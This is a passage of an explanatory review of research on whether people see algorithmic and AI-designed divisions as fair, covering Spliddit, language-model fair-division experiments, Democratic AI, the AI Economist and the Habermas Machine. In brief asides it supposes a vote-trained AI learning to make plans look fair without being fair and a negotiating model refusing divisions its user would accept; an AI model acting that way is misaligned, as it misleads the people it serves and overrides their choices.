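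When participants could choose whether a human or an algorithm would decide, they chose the algorithm about 63% of the time. Chugunova and Luhan had expected people to choose it because they feared a human would be biased. To test this, they asked everyone whether they preferred a painting by Klee or one by Kandinsky, a standard way to create groups in the laboratory. In some sessions they revealed these preferences, so the human decider could favour people with the same taste. Revealing them made no difference to how often participants chose the algorithm.

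People who had earned more than their partner through effort or talent were more likely to choose a human. They may have expected a person to appreciate what they had done.

The algorithm may have been popular because it drew on many people's views. Participants were told that it would choose a fair division based on a survey of several hundred people, whereas the alternative was the view of one stranger. They might have made the same choice if a clerk had applied the survey results by hand.

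After seeing the results, participants who experienced both human and algorithmic decisions rated the human ones about a quarter of a point fairer on a seven-point scale and were more satisfied with them. An analysis that pooled all participants found no significant difference in fairness ratings, so this small gap depends on the method of analysis.

Divisions that followed no recognisable principle lowered participants' fairness ratings by about 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 for losing tokens. People accepted an equal split of everything, or no redistribution at all, even when they would have chosen differently themselves. They objected when the decider redistributed what people had earned by effort or talent but not what they had won in the coin toss. One participant who gained from such a division still called it unfair to the other player.

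About 12% of the algorithm's decisions were inconsistent in this way, compared with 5% of the human decisions. The algorithm drew its decision separately for each kind of token, so it could combine the views of people who disagreed. Suppose half the respondents want to share all tokens equally and half want to share none. If an algorithm draws separately for effort and talent, half the time it will share only one of the two, which no respondent wanted. The designer could avoid this by having the algorithm draw one principle and apply it to every token.

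The extra inconsistency accounts for only about 0.1 of a point in the algorithm's overall rating (7 percentage points × 1.4). But the people who receive an inconsistent division are the most likely to protest.

An optimiser that trades off several aims, like the one behind Boston's school timetable, can create the same problem. A parent whose child's school had its schedule moved by two hours, while a similar school nearby kept the same hours, might have found no single principle that explained both decisions, even though the timetable as a whole scored well.

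### Impartiality and individual cases

People often see algorithms as more objective than humans. In earlier work reviewed by Chugunova and Luhan, people considered advice from an expert system more objective and rational than identical advice from a person. Bai and colleagues ran a field experiment in an Alibaba warehouse, where workers collected items from lists. Workers who got their lists from a computer terminal thought the allocation was fairer than workers who got theirs from a manager did, and they picked almost 20% more efficiently.

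People who see an algorithm as impartial may still want a human to decide. Gogoll and Uhl found in 2018 that people preferred to have a human make decisions that affected third parties, and punished others for choosing an algorithm. Bigman and Gray found that people disliked algorithms making moral decisions, even when the decisions were good for the people affected.

One explanation is that people think algorithms leave out what is particular to a case. Newman and colleagues found in 2020 that people thought AI decisions about promotions and performance reduced a person to a few measurable features. Longoni and colleagues found a similar objection to medical recommendations from algorithms. An algorithm that applies the same rule to everyone can still seem unfair to people if the rule ignores something important about them. England's A-level students made much the same complaint about Ofqual's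 model.

This may also explain why opinions of algorithms vary so much between experiments. Personal circumstances have little bearing on a list of items to collect in a warehouse. In *Ruled by robots*, the human decider saw only the participants' tokens and sometimes their choice of painting, so a human could give them little more individual attention than the algorithm could. In a school district, a family might want officials to know that a parent works a fixed hospital shift or that a child has epilepsy. The experiment's 63% is a poor guide to how many such families would choose an algorithm.

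### Planners with and without a stake

People are probably not much more forgiving of an unfair plan when the AI that designed it gains nothing from it. In the Osaka experiment, responders refused low offers as often from an AI whose earnings went to nobody as from a person. Older results suggested greater leniency, but more recent experiments have mostly failed to find it. People also do not seem to judge software with no stake much more harshly just because it is software. When the planner has no stake, how the plan treats people is likely to matter more than whether a person or a computer designed it.

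Even this conclusion involves some guesswork, because none of these experiments measured how often people would refuse a plan from an AI that takes no share, which is what a school district would most need to know. Participants in *Ruled by robots* could rate a division but not refuse it, and in the experiments that allowed refusal, participants were bargaining against the AI for a share.

When an AI belongs to an interested party, such as a delivery company that uses it to set couriers' pay, people's reactions to its offers depend heavily on who owns it. The laboratory results do not transfer easily to this case, because the AI's earnings there benefited other participants. A responder may accept a low offer to avoid hurting a fellow participant, but would probably feel less sympathy for a company that profits from underpaying its staff. The Canadians surveyed in the 1980s likewise objected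 far more to a doll auction when the proceeds went to the store than when they went to charity. Couriers would probably judge a low offer from the company's AI much as they would judge one from its manager.

Some people may avoid dealing with the AI. *For What It's Worth* (Erlei, Das and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment in which many responders preferred to bargain with a human rather than an autonomous AI, even when this cost them money. Couriers who can work for another company could also avoid the AI, while those who can't might have to accept the pay and resent it.

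AI does not always make stingy offers. Polachek and colleagues tested ten language models as proposers and found that four were consistently more generous than people. *How does AI Distribute the pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) found that some models offered more than half, and that models gave up more of the total when the responder was human. But a company that can instruct its software to bargain harder has little reason to leave it that generous.

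An owner with a stake in the outcome can also arouse suspicion when the division is reasonable. In *Ruled by robots*, revealing participants' choice of painting made favouritism possible and lowered ratings of fairness and satisfaction by about 0.3 of a point. The fall in fairness ratings did not depend on whether participants stood to gain or lose from the favouritism. Couriers might therefore distrust a pay scheme that the company could have tilted, even if it had not.

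## Are divisions that are fair by mathematical proof seen as fair?

An AI's owner could try to answer suspicions of favouritism with a mathematical proof that a division is fair. Economists and computer scientists have designed algorithms with such proofs, and a free website called Spliddit offered them to the public. The computer scientist Ariel Procaccia and his students at Carnegie Mellon University built the site, which ran from 2014 to 2022, according to *Multi-Apartment Rent Division* (2024). It divided rent, chores, belongings, taxi fares and credit for group work. *Mathematical Foundations for Social Computing* (2020) quotes the site's promise of "indisputable fairness guarantees". In experiments, about a third of users did not agree that Spliddit's results were fair.

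### What the algorithms guarantee

Fair-division algorithms can be designed to find a division that is envy-free, meaning nobody would rather have someone else's share, and Pareto-efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making someone else worse off. They can also be designed to find an equitable division, in which everyone benefits equally from their own share or finds their own chores equally burdensome.

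Suppose Ana and Ben have five jobs to divide each week, and each spreads 100 points of dislike over them.

| Job | Ana | Ben |
|--|--|--|
| Cleaning the bathroom | 60 | 40 |
| Washing up (each of four evenings) | 10 | 15 |

An algorithm can give Ben the bathroom and Ana all the washing-up. Ana rates the burden of her share at 4 × 10 = 40 points and Ben rates his at 40, so the division is equitable. It is also envy-free, because Ana would rate Ben's job at 60 and Ben would rate Ana's jobs at 4 × 15 = 60. It is Pareto-efficient because lightening either person's load would add to the other's.

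But Ana does four jobs and Ben does one. If each job takes half an hour, she works for two hours and he works for 30 minutes. Moving one evening's washing-up to Ben would make the count as even as possible, at three jobs to two. But he would then rate the burden of his own share at 55 points and Ana's at 45, so he would envy her. If Ana counts hours and Ben counts points, they will disagree about which rota is fair.

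An envy-free division may not exist when the items cannot be split. If two people want the same painting, whoever goes without it will envy the other. Rent is easier to divide because a lower price can make up for a worse room. Spliddit's guarantees therefore varied by problem; for example, its rent tool guaranteed envy-freeness and efficiency, while its chore tool guaranteed equitability and efficiency.

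### What people thought of Spliddit's results

In *Algorithmic Mediation in Group Decisions*, Lee and Baykal (2017) had groups of two to five people use Spliddit. The first study covered 55 people in 20 sessions. Some divided the rent or chores for an imaginary flat. Others divided real snacks or the credit for a guessing game, and each person's credit determined their share of a $10 prize. Participants then rated how much they agreed that the results were fair on a seven-point scale.

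On average, participants rated the fairness of their own result 5.04 and the group's 4.95. But 30% rated their own result 4 or less, and 36% rated the group's that low. Since 4 is the midpoint, these percentages include people with no firm opinion, so the shares who thought the result was unfair are smaller.

Interviews helped explain the low ratings. About two-thirds of participants thought a fair division had to be even in quantity or money value, including some whose own preferences had been satisfied. One person who had received more than the others called this nice, "but it's also not fair". Nine participants thought preferences and even shares mattered equally, and that one could make up for the other. One of them accepted a flatmate cooking only twice a week because that flatmate had also taken on the dusting, which the others disliked.

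Some participants wanted to give up part of their share to somebody who was older, had less money or felt more strongly, but Spliddit had no way to record this. Its tools for goods and credit also gave everyone the same number of points to spend, so a person who hardly cared about the snacks had as much influence as someone who cared a lot.

People entered their preferences privately, which made uneven results harder to understand. In the example, Ana would see that Ben had only one job, but not that her four jobs would have been a 60-point burden for him.

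Others liked the website for the same lack of human contact. Nine participants thought it was fairer because a computer has no interests of its own, and 14 thought it could help people avoid awkward conversations.

The first study had no comparison group, so it could not show whether people would have preferred another method. In the second study, 103 people divided real chores and then did them in a kitchen laboratory. The chores were washing 11 dishes, mopping the floor, sorting rubbish, making tea and coffee, and sorting 80 scattered papers. Sixteen groups used Spliddit, and 17 had ten minutes to agree on a division by talking.

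People who had talked rated their own result 6 on average, compared with 4.76 for people who had used Spliddit. They also rated the group's result 6, compared with about 4 among Spliddit users. Doing the chores did not change their ratings.

Lee and Baykal expected the difference to depend on interpersonal power, meaning how much people tend to lead and influence groups. Participants with more interpersonal power judged the group's result much fairer after a discussion, while those with little judged the two methods about equally fair. This result is only borderline significant (p = 0.05), and interpersonal power did not affect how people rated their own share.

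People who knew more about programming tended to find their own algorithmic result less fair, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). Lee and Baykal had predicted that these people would view the algorithm more favourably. They suggest that people with programming knowledge may have expected to control the result through their inputs, or may have known more about the limitations of algorithms.

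Discussion let each group choose its own idea of fairness. Some groups gave each job to whoever could do it fastest, for example by having someone who had worked in kitchens make the lemonade. About a quarter of the people in these groups made compromises for the others, and about a quarter assumed that others were content because they had volunteered for their jobs.

A discussion can produce high fairness ratings while favouring confident people. One participant took the lead, argued that all the jobs took about the same time, and got first pick. Another kept quiet while the others chose, then took the dishes because they were still available and better than sorting rubbish.

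The experiment also cannot show which part of the discussion mattered. People who talked could see one another's preferences, change the criterion and reject a proposal, and they may also have ended up with different divisions. Lee and other colleagues studied transparency and control further in a 2019 study. The participants in the kitchen were also mostly strangers in small groups, so the results may not apply to a school district, which cannot settle its timetable in a ten-minute conversation.

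### Errors in the preferences people enter

A proof of envy-freeness applies to the numbers people type in, which may not describe what they want. Lee and Baykal found that people used rough rules to turn their feelings into numbers. The chore tool picked one job at random and asked people how many times they would do another job instead of that one. Some people gave extreme answers, such as preferring to cook ten times rather than dust once, which skewed the division for the whole group. Others entered false numbers to get what they wanted or to help somebody else.

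Suppose Ana's true dislike is 30 points for the bathroom and 17.5 for each evening of washing up, but she exaggerates her dislike of the bathroom and enters the numbers in the table. The algorithm gives her the washing-up. Her true dislike of it is 4 × 17.5 = 70 points, so she would gladly swap with Ben, but the program would still report that the division is envy-free.

Some errors matter less when there are many things to divide. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions about random errors, that maximising the total reported value is still very likely to give an envy-free division if there are enough items per person. This result is little help to four flatmates with only six chores, and it does not cover someone like Ana, whose error is not random but an exaggeration in one direction.

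### Choosing among envy-free divisions

People can also enter accurate preferences and still dislike the criterion. *Which Is the Fairest (Rent Division) of Them All?* (Gal, Mash and colleagues, 2016) gives an example with three rooms and a total rent of $3. Each tenant values a different room at $3 and the other two at nothing. If the first tenant pays the whole $3 and the others pay nothing, the division is envy-free, because the first tenant's benefit is 3 − 3 = 0 and would also be 0 in either of the free rooms. Charging everyone $1 is also envy-free and gives each tenant a benefit of $2.

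In general, tenant *i*, who gets room *i*, has no envy if

*v*(*i*, *i*) − *p*(*i*) ≥ *v*(*i*, *j*) − *p*(*j*) for every room *j*

where *v*(*i*, *j*) is the value tenant *i* puts on room *j*, and *p*(*j*) is its price. Many sets of prices may satisfy this condition. In April 2015, Spliddit began using a method that first assigns the rooms to produce the largest total value. Then, from all the envy-free prices, it chooses those that give the worst-off tenant the largest benefit. Gal and colleagues proved that these prices also make the gap between the best-off and worst-off tenants as small as envy-freeness allows.

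They then asked 46 Spliddit users to compare this solution with an arbitrary envy-free one for their own flat. They slightly altered the other tenants' valuations to protect their privacy. One user, whom they call Hugo, valued his room at $2,403 and would have paid $2,382 under the arbitrary solution, a benefit of $21. His flatmates' benefits were $186 and $825. The new method gave each of the three a benefit of $344.

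| Rating out of 5 | Arbitrary envy-free prices | New prices |
|--|--|--|
| Happiness with own room and price | 3.19 | 4.27 |
| Fairness of the others' allocation | 2.82 | 4.15 |

This is good evidence that people care how evenly a division spreads its benefits, and that an algorithm can take this into account. It reveals little about whether they value envy-freeness itself, because both solutions were envy-free. Unlike Lee and Baykal's participants, the users also saw a chart of everyone's benefits. Only 13% of the people invited took part, and they may have been unusually interested in the website.

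### Equal benefits or no envy?

In *Distributing Indivisible Goods Fairly*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) asked students to divide goods among people with different preferences. In one problem, three people had to share three goods and 5 units of money, and valued the goods as follows.

| | Good A | Good B | Good C |
|--|--|--|--|
| Person 1 | 45 | 30 | 25 |
| Person 2 | 35 | 40 | 25 |
| Person 3 | 50 | 5 | 45 |

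Giving A to person 1, B to person 2 and C to person 3 produces benefits of 45, 40 and 45. If person 2 also gets the money, everyone has 45, but person 3 envies person 1, because A would be worth 50 to person 3. If person 3 gets the money instead, nobody is envious, but the benefits are 45, 40 and 50.

*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) reports that 55.1% of the human respondents proposed the equal division, while 12.7% proposed the efficient, envy-free division.

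People made similar choices when they bargained for money. In *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, Herreiner and Puppe (2007) had 204 people in Bonn divide objects that were worth different amounts to each of them. Groups that did not agree within 10 or 12 minutes earned nothing for that round. About 70% of the divisions minimized the difference in payoffs, while 51% of those between two people and 31% of those among three were envy-free.

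To isolate the effect of envy, the researchers compared problems in which pairs mostly chose between two efficient divisions, one with payoffs that differed by 1 and one with payoffs that differed by 17. When the more equal division left one person envious, 62 pairs chose it and 4 chose the unequal, envy-free one. When the more equal division was also envy-free, 66 pairs chose it and none chose the unequal one. Envy-freeness had a small but statistically significant effect.

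These experiments probably understate how much people care about envy. As Herreiner and Puppe acknowledge, the objects were only tokens for money. Somebody who "envied" another's tokens had no lasting reason to want them, whereas a person who gets the dark bedroom has to live in it.

The players also knew what each object was worth to everyone, so they could equalise benefits. Lee and Baykal's participants could not see one another's valuations and often wanted equal quantities instead. People may try to equalise whatever they can observe. If so, showing Ana how much Ben dislikes washing up might make her more willing to do four jobs while he does one.

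### When is a share good enough?

When no envy-free division exists, a designer has to settle for a weaker guarantee. *Fair Like Us?* uses answers from 150 people, mostly in the United States and Canada, who imagined being one of four pirates dividing ten items. In one case, the treasure was worth $236 to the participant, who received a trophy and a jacket worth $73. This share is proportional because it is worth at least a quarter of the total, which is $59. But the division would not be envy-free if another pirate had the diamond, the radio and the treasure map, which would be worth $90 to the participant.

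A still weaker guarantee allows one person to envy another's share if ignoring one item in that share would remove the envy. About half the time, participants accepted shares that met only weak guarantees like this one. A designer who needed everyone to agree could therefore fail even with a division that passes a formal test.

The wording of the question also made a large difference. When researchers asked whether a share was acceptable, 73% of answers were yes. When they asked people whether they wanted to keep or swap their share, 31% chose to keep it. The researchers counted keeping a share as judging it fair, but someone might think a share is fair and still swap it for a better one, so the second question probably understates perceived fairness.

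Telling people how the others valued the shares made them less likely to judge their own share fair (47%, down from 58%). This seems to conflict with Lee and Baykal's finding that people wanted to know one another's preferences. However, people in a discussion could use that knowledge to change the division, while the imaginary pirates could at most ask for a swap. Showing flatmates everyone's valuations might therefore make the rota seem less fair if they cannot change it.

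### Divisions proposed by language models

Flatmates can now ask a chatbot for a fair division without choosing a criterion. In *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026) asked three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to divide goods "fairly" in invented problems and in 4,835 real ones from Spliddit.

On average, the models' divisions achieved 92–94% of the largest possible total value, compared with 86% for Spliddit's algorithm for goods. But they scored only 17–36%, compared with 100% for Spliddit's algorithm, on a measure of how close each division came to leaving no one envious of another person's share with one item removed. The models did better on the real problems than on comparable invented ones. Telling the models that the goods were heirlooms for siblings made little difference.

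Hosseini and Khanna compared models of the same generation with Herreiner and Puppe's human respondents. In one problem, 32.6% of people chose the only division with equal benefits. GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. But when given a menu of divisions, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually picked the equal one. This suggests that they failed to propose it partly because they had trouble finding it, which should be much easier for current models.

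More capable models do not necessarily judge fairness as people do. In *Fair Like Us?*, GPT-5.6-Terra and other models took the pirate roles that people had played. They ranked the formal criteria in much the same order as people, but the most advanced models almost never accepted shares that met only the weaker guarantees. GPT-5.6-Terra matched individual people's answers 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, matched them 67% of the time.

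When a swap could benefit both sides, the models also made one over 80% of the time, while people did so less than half the time. But most of the models never made a swap that helped another pirate and left themselves worse off, whereas a substantial share of people did. A model negotiating for a user could therefore refuse a division that the user would have accepted as good enough or as a favour to a friend.

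None of these experiments asked people to live with a division that a language model had proposed, so they cannot show how often people would refuse one. They show that asking for a "fair" division leaves the choice of criterion to the model. Cookson and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro followed a fairness criterion more reliably when the prompt stated it as a mathematical problem and did not mention fairness. Flatmates could likewise give the model a rule such as equal hours, but they would first have to agree on the rule.

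## Can an AI learn to propose policies that people will vote for?

Flatmates who ask a chatbot for a fair division have to agree on a rule or let the model choose one. Researchers have also tried a method that doesn't require anyone to define fairness in advance. They let people experience different rules, record how they vote, and train an AI to propose rules that win votes. Google DeepMind published the best-known example, Democratic AI, in 2022. The AI designed a rule for sharing money that won more votes than several rules people had designed.

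Training an AI to win votes differs from treating acceptance as a constraint, because the AI is trained to find the plan with the most support, whatever its total. In the earlier example of 100 households, a designer who needed only a majority would choose plan B, which has a total of 260 and 55% support. A vote-maximising AI would choose plan C, which has 80% support but a total of 200.

### The investment game

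In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had groups of four people play an online game for real money. In each round, one player (the "head") received 10 coins, and the other three ("tail" players) each received 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, depending on the group. Players chose how many coins to put into a common project and kept the rest. The project grew by 60%, and a referee divided it among the four.

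The group earns most when everyone contributes everything. But if the referee divides the project's proceeds equally, a player gets back only 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 for each coin contributed. A selfish player therefore contributes nothing and takes a share of what the others put in. Contributions did fall over ten rounds under this rule.

The researchers compared three standard rules, based on the same ideals as in Cappelen's experiment with Norwegian students. The strict egalitarian rule is the equal division just described, and the libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. Unlike Cappelen's version, the liberal egalitarian rule pays players according to the fraction of their own coins they contribute, so a player who gives 2 coins out of 2 earns as much as one who gives 10 out of 10.

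The libertarian rule removed the temptation to free-ride, and contributions rose, but the head player stayed much richer than the others. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, poorer players learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat when the others had little.

### Training on simulated voters

Training an AI on live players would have been slow and expensive, so the researchers built simulated ones. They recorded about 4,000 people in pilot games and trained neural networks to predict how many coins a player would contribute next. They also needed the simulated players to vote. In the pilots, votes depended most on a player's payout relative to the coins he or she started with, so the researchers set the probability of voting for rule A over rule B at

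*P*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

where *r* is the player's payout divided by his or her starting coins, added up over ten rounds.

The AI then learned by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. It divided the project in thousands of simulated games, and training adjusted it towards whatever won more votes. Its opponent was the liberal egalitarian rule, which had won a simulated tournament against other rules. New human players then tried the AI's rule and a rival for ten rounds each and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

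The voting formula gives the AI a strong reason to help poorer players. If two rules are otherwise equal, giving a player who starts with 2 coins one extra coin over the whole game raises the chance of winning that player's vote from 50% to 67%. For a player who starts with 10 coins, the chance rises only to about 53%. The three tail players also have more votes than the one head player.

### The rule the AI found

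The AI's rule was a neural network with no simple formula, but it had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could map how it responded to different contributions. It broadly followed the liberal egalitarian rule. The main difference was that it returned almost nothing to players who contributed less than about half their coins.

Suppose the head contributes 6 of 10 coins and the other players, who have 4 each, contribute 3, 1 and 0. The project grows from 10 coins to 16. The last column below illustrates the AI's approach, which pays nothing to low contributors and divides the coins among the other players according to the fraction of their own coins they contributed.

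| Player's contribution | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian | Similar to the AI's rule |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| 6 of 10 | 4 | 9.6 | 6 | About 7 |
| 3 of 4 | 4 | 4.8 | 7.5 | About 9 |
| 1 of 4 | 4 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0 of 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under equal shares, the player who contributed nothing ends with 8 coins, the same as the head, who put in 6. In the last column, the free rider has only the original 4. The poorer player who contributed 3 coins ends with about 10, close to the head's 11, although the head started with far more. The player who contributed one coin loses it, and would have done better to give nothing or at least half.

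### How people voted

The AI's rule won every contest overall.

| Rival | Players | Votes for the AI's rule |
|--|--|--|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on selfish simulated players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players, who trained for up to an hour and earned £2 for each vote. They responded less to contributions than the AI did, and rewarded poorer players too little for giving generously.

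The researchers trained the fourth rival in the same way as the AI's rule, but with simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. When starting amounts were unequal, it gave most of the money from the project to the three poorer players, who could outvote the head. When real people played, the head soon stopped contributing, and the group earned less. Data on how people behave therefore helped the AI find a more popular rule, though it made no difference when everyone started with the same amount.

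The simulated voters were less accurate than the overall results suggest. A preprint of the study, *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), gives separate results for each level of inequality. The results against the liberal egalitarian rule were as follows.

| Coins for each tail player | Real votes for the AI's rule | Simulated votes |
|--|--|--|
| 2 | 43.5% | 51.3% |
| 4 | 51.8% | 51.0% |
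| 6 | 58.2% | 51.6% |
| 8 | 51.1% | 51.5% |
| 10 | 64.5% | 51.9% |

The simulation predicted a narrow win for the AI's rule at every level of inequality. Real support ranged from 43.5% to 64.5%, and the rule lost in the most unequal groups. Simulated votes depended only on each voter's relative payout, but the researchers found signs that unmodelled factors also influenced real votes.

### Did people vote for fairness or for money?

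After voting, players answered seven questions about the two referees, including which was fairer. Players who called a referee fairer were more likely to have voted for it. But by far the best predictor of a player's vote was which referee they expected to earn more under. Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was "mostly, but not exclusively, self-interested". The link with fairness could be weaker than it looks, since players judged fairness after voting and may have been justifying their choice.

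Relative payout largely reflects self-interest, although it may sound like a measure of fairness. Each player's starting coins stayed the same throughout, so the rule that gave a player the higher relative payout also gave that player more money. Adding inequality and other players' payouts to the statistical model of voting made it fit the votes less well. Democratic AI therefore shows that an AI can learn to win votes, but provides little evidence that the AI learned what people consider fair.

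Voting for a rule in this game also differs from consenting to a tax. The players were strangers who could earn up to £8 in about half an hour, and their jobs and homes did not depend on the result. They voted after trying both rules, as Stockholm's residents did after the trial of the congestion charge, but most governments have to win approval for a tax before people have experienced it. The players also did not know that one referee was an AI, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that, if they had known, some might have preferred the human referee simply because the other was an AI.

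The vote had real consequences. A rule's chance of being used in the last four rounds equalled its share of the group's votes, so each player controlled a quarter of the decision. Players who voted against their own interests risked losing money, whereas a voter in a national referendum has almost no chance of changing the result.

### Majorities and minorities

Most elections do not use a lottery, so a minority that loses the vote gets nothing. An AI trained to win votes can exploit this. Suppose 100 households each vote for any plan that benefits them, and the AI can propose one of two plans. Under the first, 60 households gain 5 each and the other 40 lose 8 each, for a total of 60 × 5 − 40 × 8 = −20. Under the second, 55 households gain 10 each and the other 45 lose 1 each, for a total of +505. The AI picks the first because it wins five more votes.

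In the investment game, the head could respond to unfair treatment by keeping all 10 coins, which hurt everyone else. A rule that ignored the head was therefore unpopular even with the majority. Many real minorities have no such power. If an AI designed school hours to win a referendum, the families with the worst hours would still have to send their children to school.

Koster and colleagues acknowledge that their method could favour a majority over a minority. They suggest adding protections to the AI's objective, much as the law protects minorities from elected governments. But somebody has to decide which groups to protect and how much they can lose, and the voting was meant to settle these questions of fairness. The researchers also say that elected people should decide whether to adopt an AI's proposals.

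### A fixed objective without a vote

The AI Economist, from the software company Salesforce, is an earlier system in which the designers chose the objective themselves. Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2022), in *The AI Economist*, describe two levels of AI that learn together. At the lower level, simulated workers with different skills learn how to earn money. At the upper level, a planner learns to set their taxes. An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), describes a small world in which the workers gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. The planner sets tax rates for seven income brackets and divides the revenue equally. It tries to maximise

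equality × productivity

where equality is 1 minus the Gini index and productivity is total income.

In simulation, the AI's taxes raised equality by 47% compared with no taxes and lowered productivity by 11%. The combined score, equality multiplied by productivity, rose by about 31% (1.47 × 0.89 ≈ 1.31). It was also 16% higher than under the economist Emmanuel Saez's standard formula for optimal taxes. If the score had counted only productivity, having no taxes would have ranked first. The way the score is calculated determines how much income to give up for equality, and it doesn't account for what taxpayers think of that tradeoff.

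The researchers also tested a tax schedule from the AI on people in the United States, who played in groups of four for a bonus of up to $10. They removed trading from the game because they could not make it easy enough to use. In the first set of games, with 58 participants, the AI's taxes scored about as well as the Saez formula and significantly better than no taxes. In the second, with 51 participants, the AI's taxes scored significantly higher than all the alternatives on a measure that gives more weight to people with less money.

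These tests measured income and welfare, and the reported results include no vote on the taxes. Human players often blocked one another from reaching wood and stone or trapped others in corners, which the simulated AI workers had not learned to do. These workers also had no concern for other people's incomes, so they could not object to a tax for treating someone else badly.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the ranking of the AI's taxes depends on the chosen measure of welfare and on people not responding in ways the model leaves out. Protesting against a tax or voting out the government that introduced it would be one such response. The Salesforce researchers said they did not endorse their tax schedule for real use.

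### The rule that earned most was less popular

*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) describes a later study in which DeepMind trained an AI to maximise people's total earnings and then asked players what they thought of its decisions. Four players shared a field of 200 flowers. In each round, a manager handed out flowers, and players chose how many to keep and how many to return. The number returned grew by 40%, but the field could never hold more than 200, and the game ended if the flowers ran out.

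The first experiment had 160 groups. When the manager gave everyone equal amounts of flowers, only 5% of games lasted all 40 rounds. When players received flowers in proportion to what they had just returned, 60% lasted all 40 rounds, but never with all four players still active. Anyone who returned nothing got nothing in the next round, so they had nothing to return and could never rejoin.

The AI manager usually excluded such players for one to five rounds and then made them a generous offer. It also shared more equally when the field was fuller. Under the AI, 65% of games lasted, just over half of them with all four players, and total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule.

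The researchers then wrote a simpler rule that imitates the AI. If the field has *R* flowers, the manager divides a fraction

*w* = (*R* / 200)²²

of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players last returned. With a full field, *w* = 1 and everyone gets the same. With 190 flowers, *w* is about 0.32, and with 180 it is about 0.10, so equal sharing almost disappears once the field is a tenth below its maximum.

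In a final comparison, with 80 groups for each manager, a retrained AI produced higher total earnings than the simple rule. But players rated the simple rule fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, and were more willing to play with it again. If they had been able to choose the manager, they would probably have chosen the simple rule, even though it produced lower total earnings.

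It's unclear how much of this preference came from the rule itself. The researchers told one set of players how the simple rule worked, but deliberately told the others only that the AI aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. The simple rule also left players with more equal earnings. Players may have preferred it for the better explanation, the greater equality or both. Giving players an equally detailed account of the AI's behaviour would help separate these causes, though a neural network with a memory is hard to describe in a few sentences.

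### Group statements

Language models can apply the same approach to written statements. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a DeepMind system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in Britain each wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and another predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted the predicted rankings as votes and returned the winning statement. Members then criticised it in writing, and the system produced a revised statement in the same way.

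The researchers compared the machine's first statements with statements by human mediators, who had some training and earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time. They also preferred the revised statement to the first one in 64–68% of cases. These are preferences between two texts, so they do not show that 56% of people would accept a policy based on the machine's statement.

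Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human ones. The paper's summary also lists perceived fairness as an advantage, but the detailed results show no statistically significant difference in whether statements summarised opinions fairly or included the minority's view.

The researchers also used a text-analysis program to estimate how much weight each side received. People in the minority made up 29% of their groups on average, and their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements. After the written criticism, the weight rose to 0.36, giving the minority more influence on the wording than its share of the group. But the groups still tended to move towards the majority's position. When members disagreed at the start, the majority grew in 29–32% of discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

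The system's treatment of minorities depends on how it combines the predicted preferences. Suppose four of five members would rate statement A 6 out of 7 and the fifth would rate it 1, while all five would rate statement B 4. A has the higher average, 5 to 4, and would win a vote by four to one. A system that maximises the lowest rating would choose B. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, report that an earlier, 2022 version of the system tried both averages and lowest ratings. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead, partly because people can gain influence over an average by exaggerating how strongly they feel. However, rankings don't record that the fifth member's objection to A is stronger than the others' preference for it.

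People can also agree with a statement without giving anything up. Many Boston parents supported later starts for high schools but rejected the timetable. A statement can gain support by being vague, but a timetable has to set a start time for every school. An AI trained on endorsement may also learn to make a plan look fair without making it fair.

### Newer systems and the people who stay away

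Recent work has questioned the search for a single statement that everyone can support. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes an argument by Volpe that training a system to produce consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, in which people work out their own views by exchanging reasons. On this reading, Habermas did not think discussion should be organised around reaching agreement. One alternative, by Fish and colleagues, selects several statements that represent the range of opinions in proportion to how many people hold them. This avoids forcing a minority into a compromise, but it doesn't settle what to do when a group can adopt only one plan, such as a school district's timetable.

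Other researchers want to reduce the work people have to do. Tessler, Evans and colleagues mention the redesign of the American system for allocating donated kidneys, where public consultation led to a widely praised algorithm but took 20 years. The Habermas Machine can write a statement in seconds, but people still have to read it and respond. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This would let many more people take part, but the result would depend even more on how well software predicts what they would accept. Democratic AI's simulated voters were eight percentage points too favourable in the most unequal groups, even though they only had to choose between two ways of dividing coins.

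*The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by an AI, especially if they were sceptical of AI. If such people stay away, support among participants can overstate support in the whole group. Suppose 70% of residents take part and 60% of them endorse a plan. If everyone who stayed away would reject it, only 42% of residents accept the plan (0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42). An AI trained on the participants' answers would have no data showing that the plan lacks majority support.

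## Does a fair process make an unwelcome outcome acceptable?

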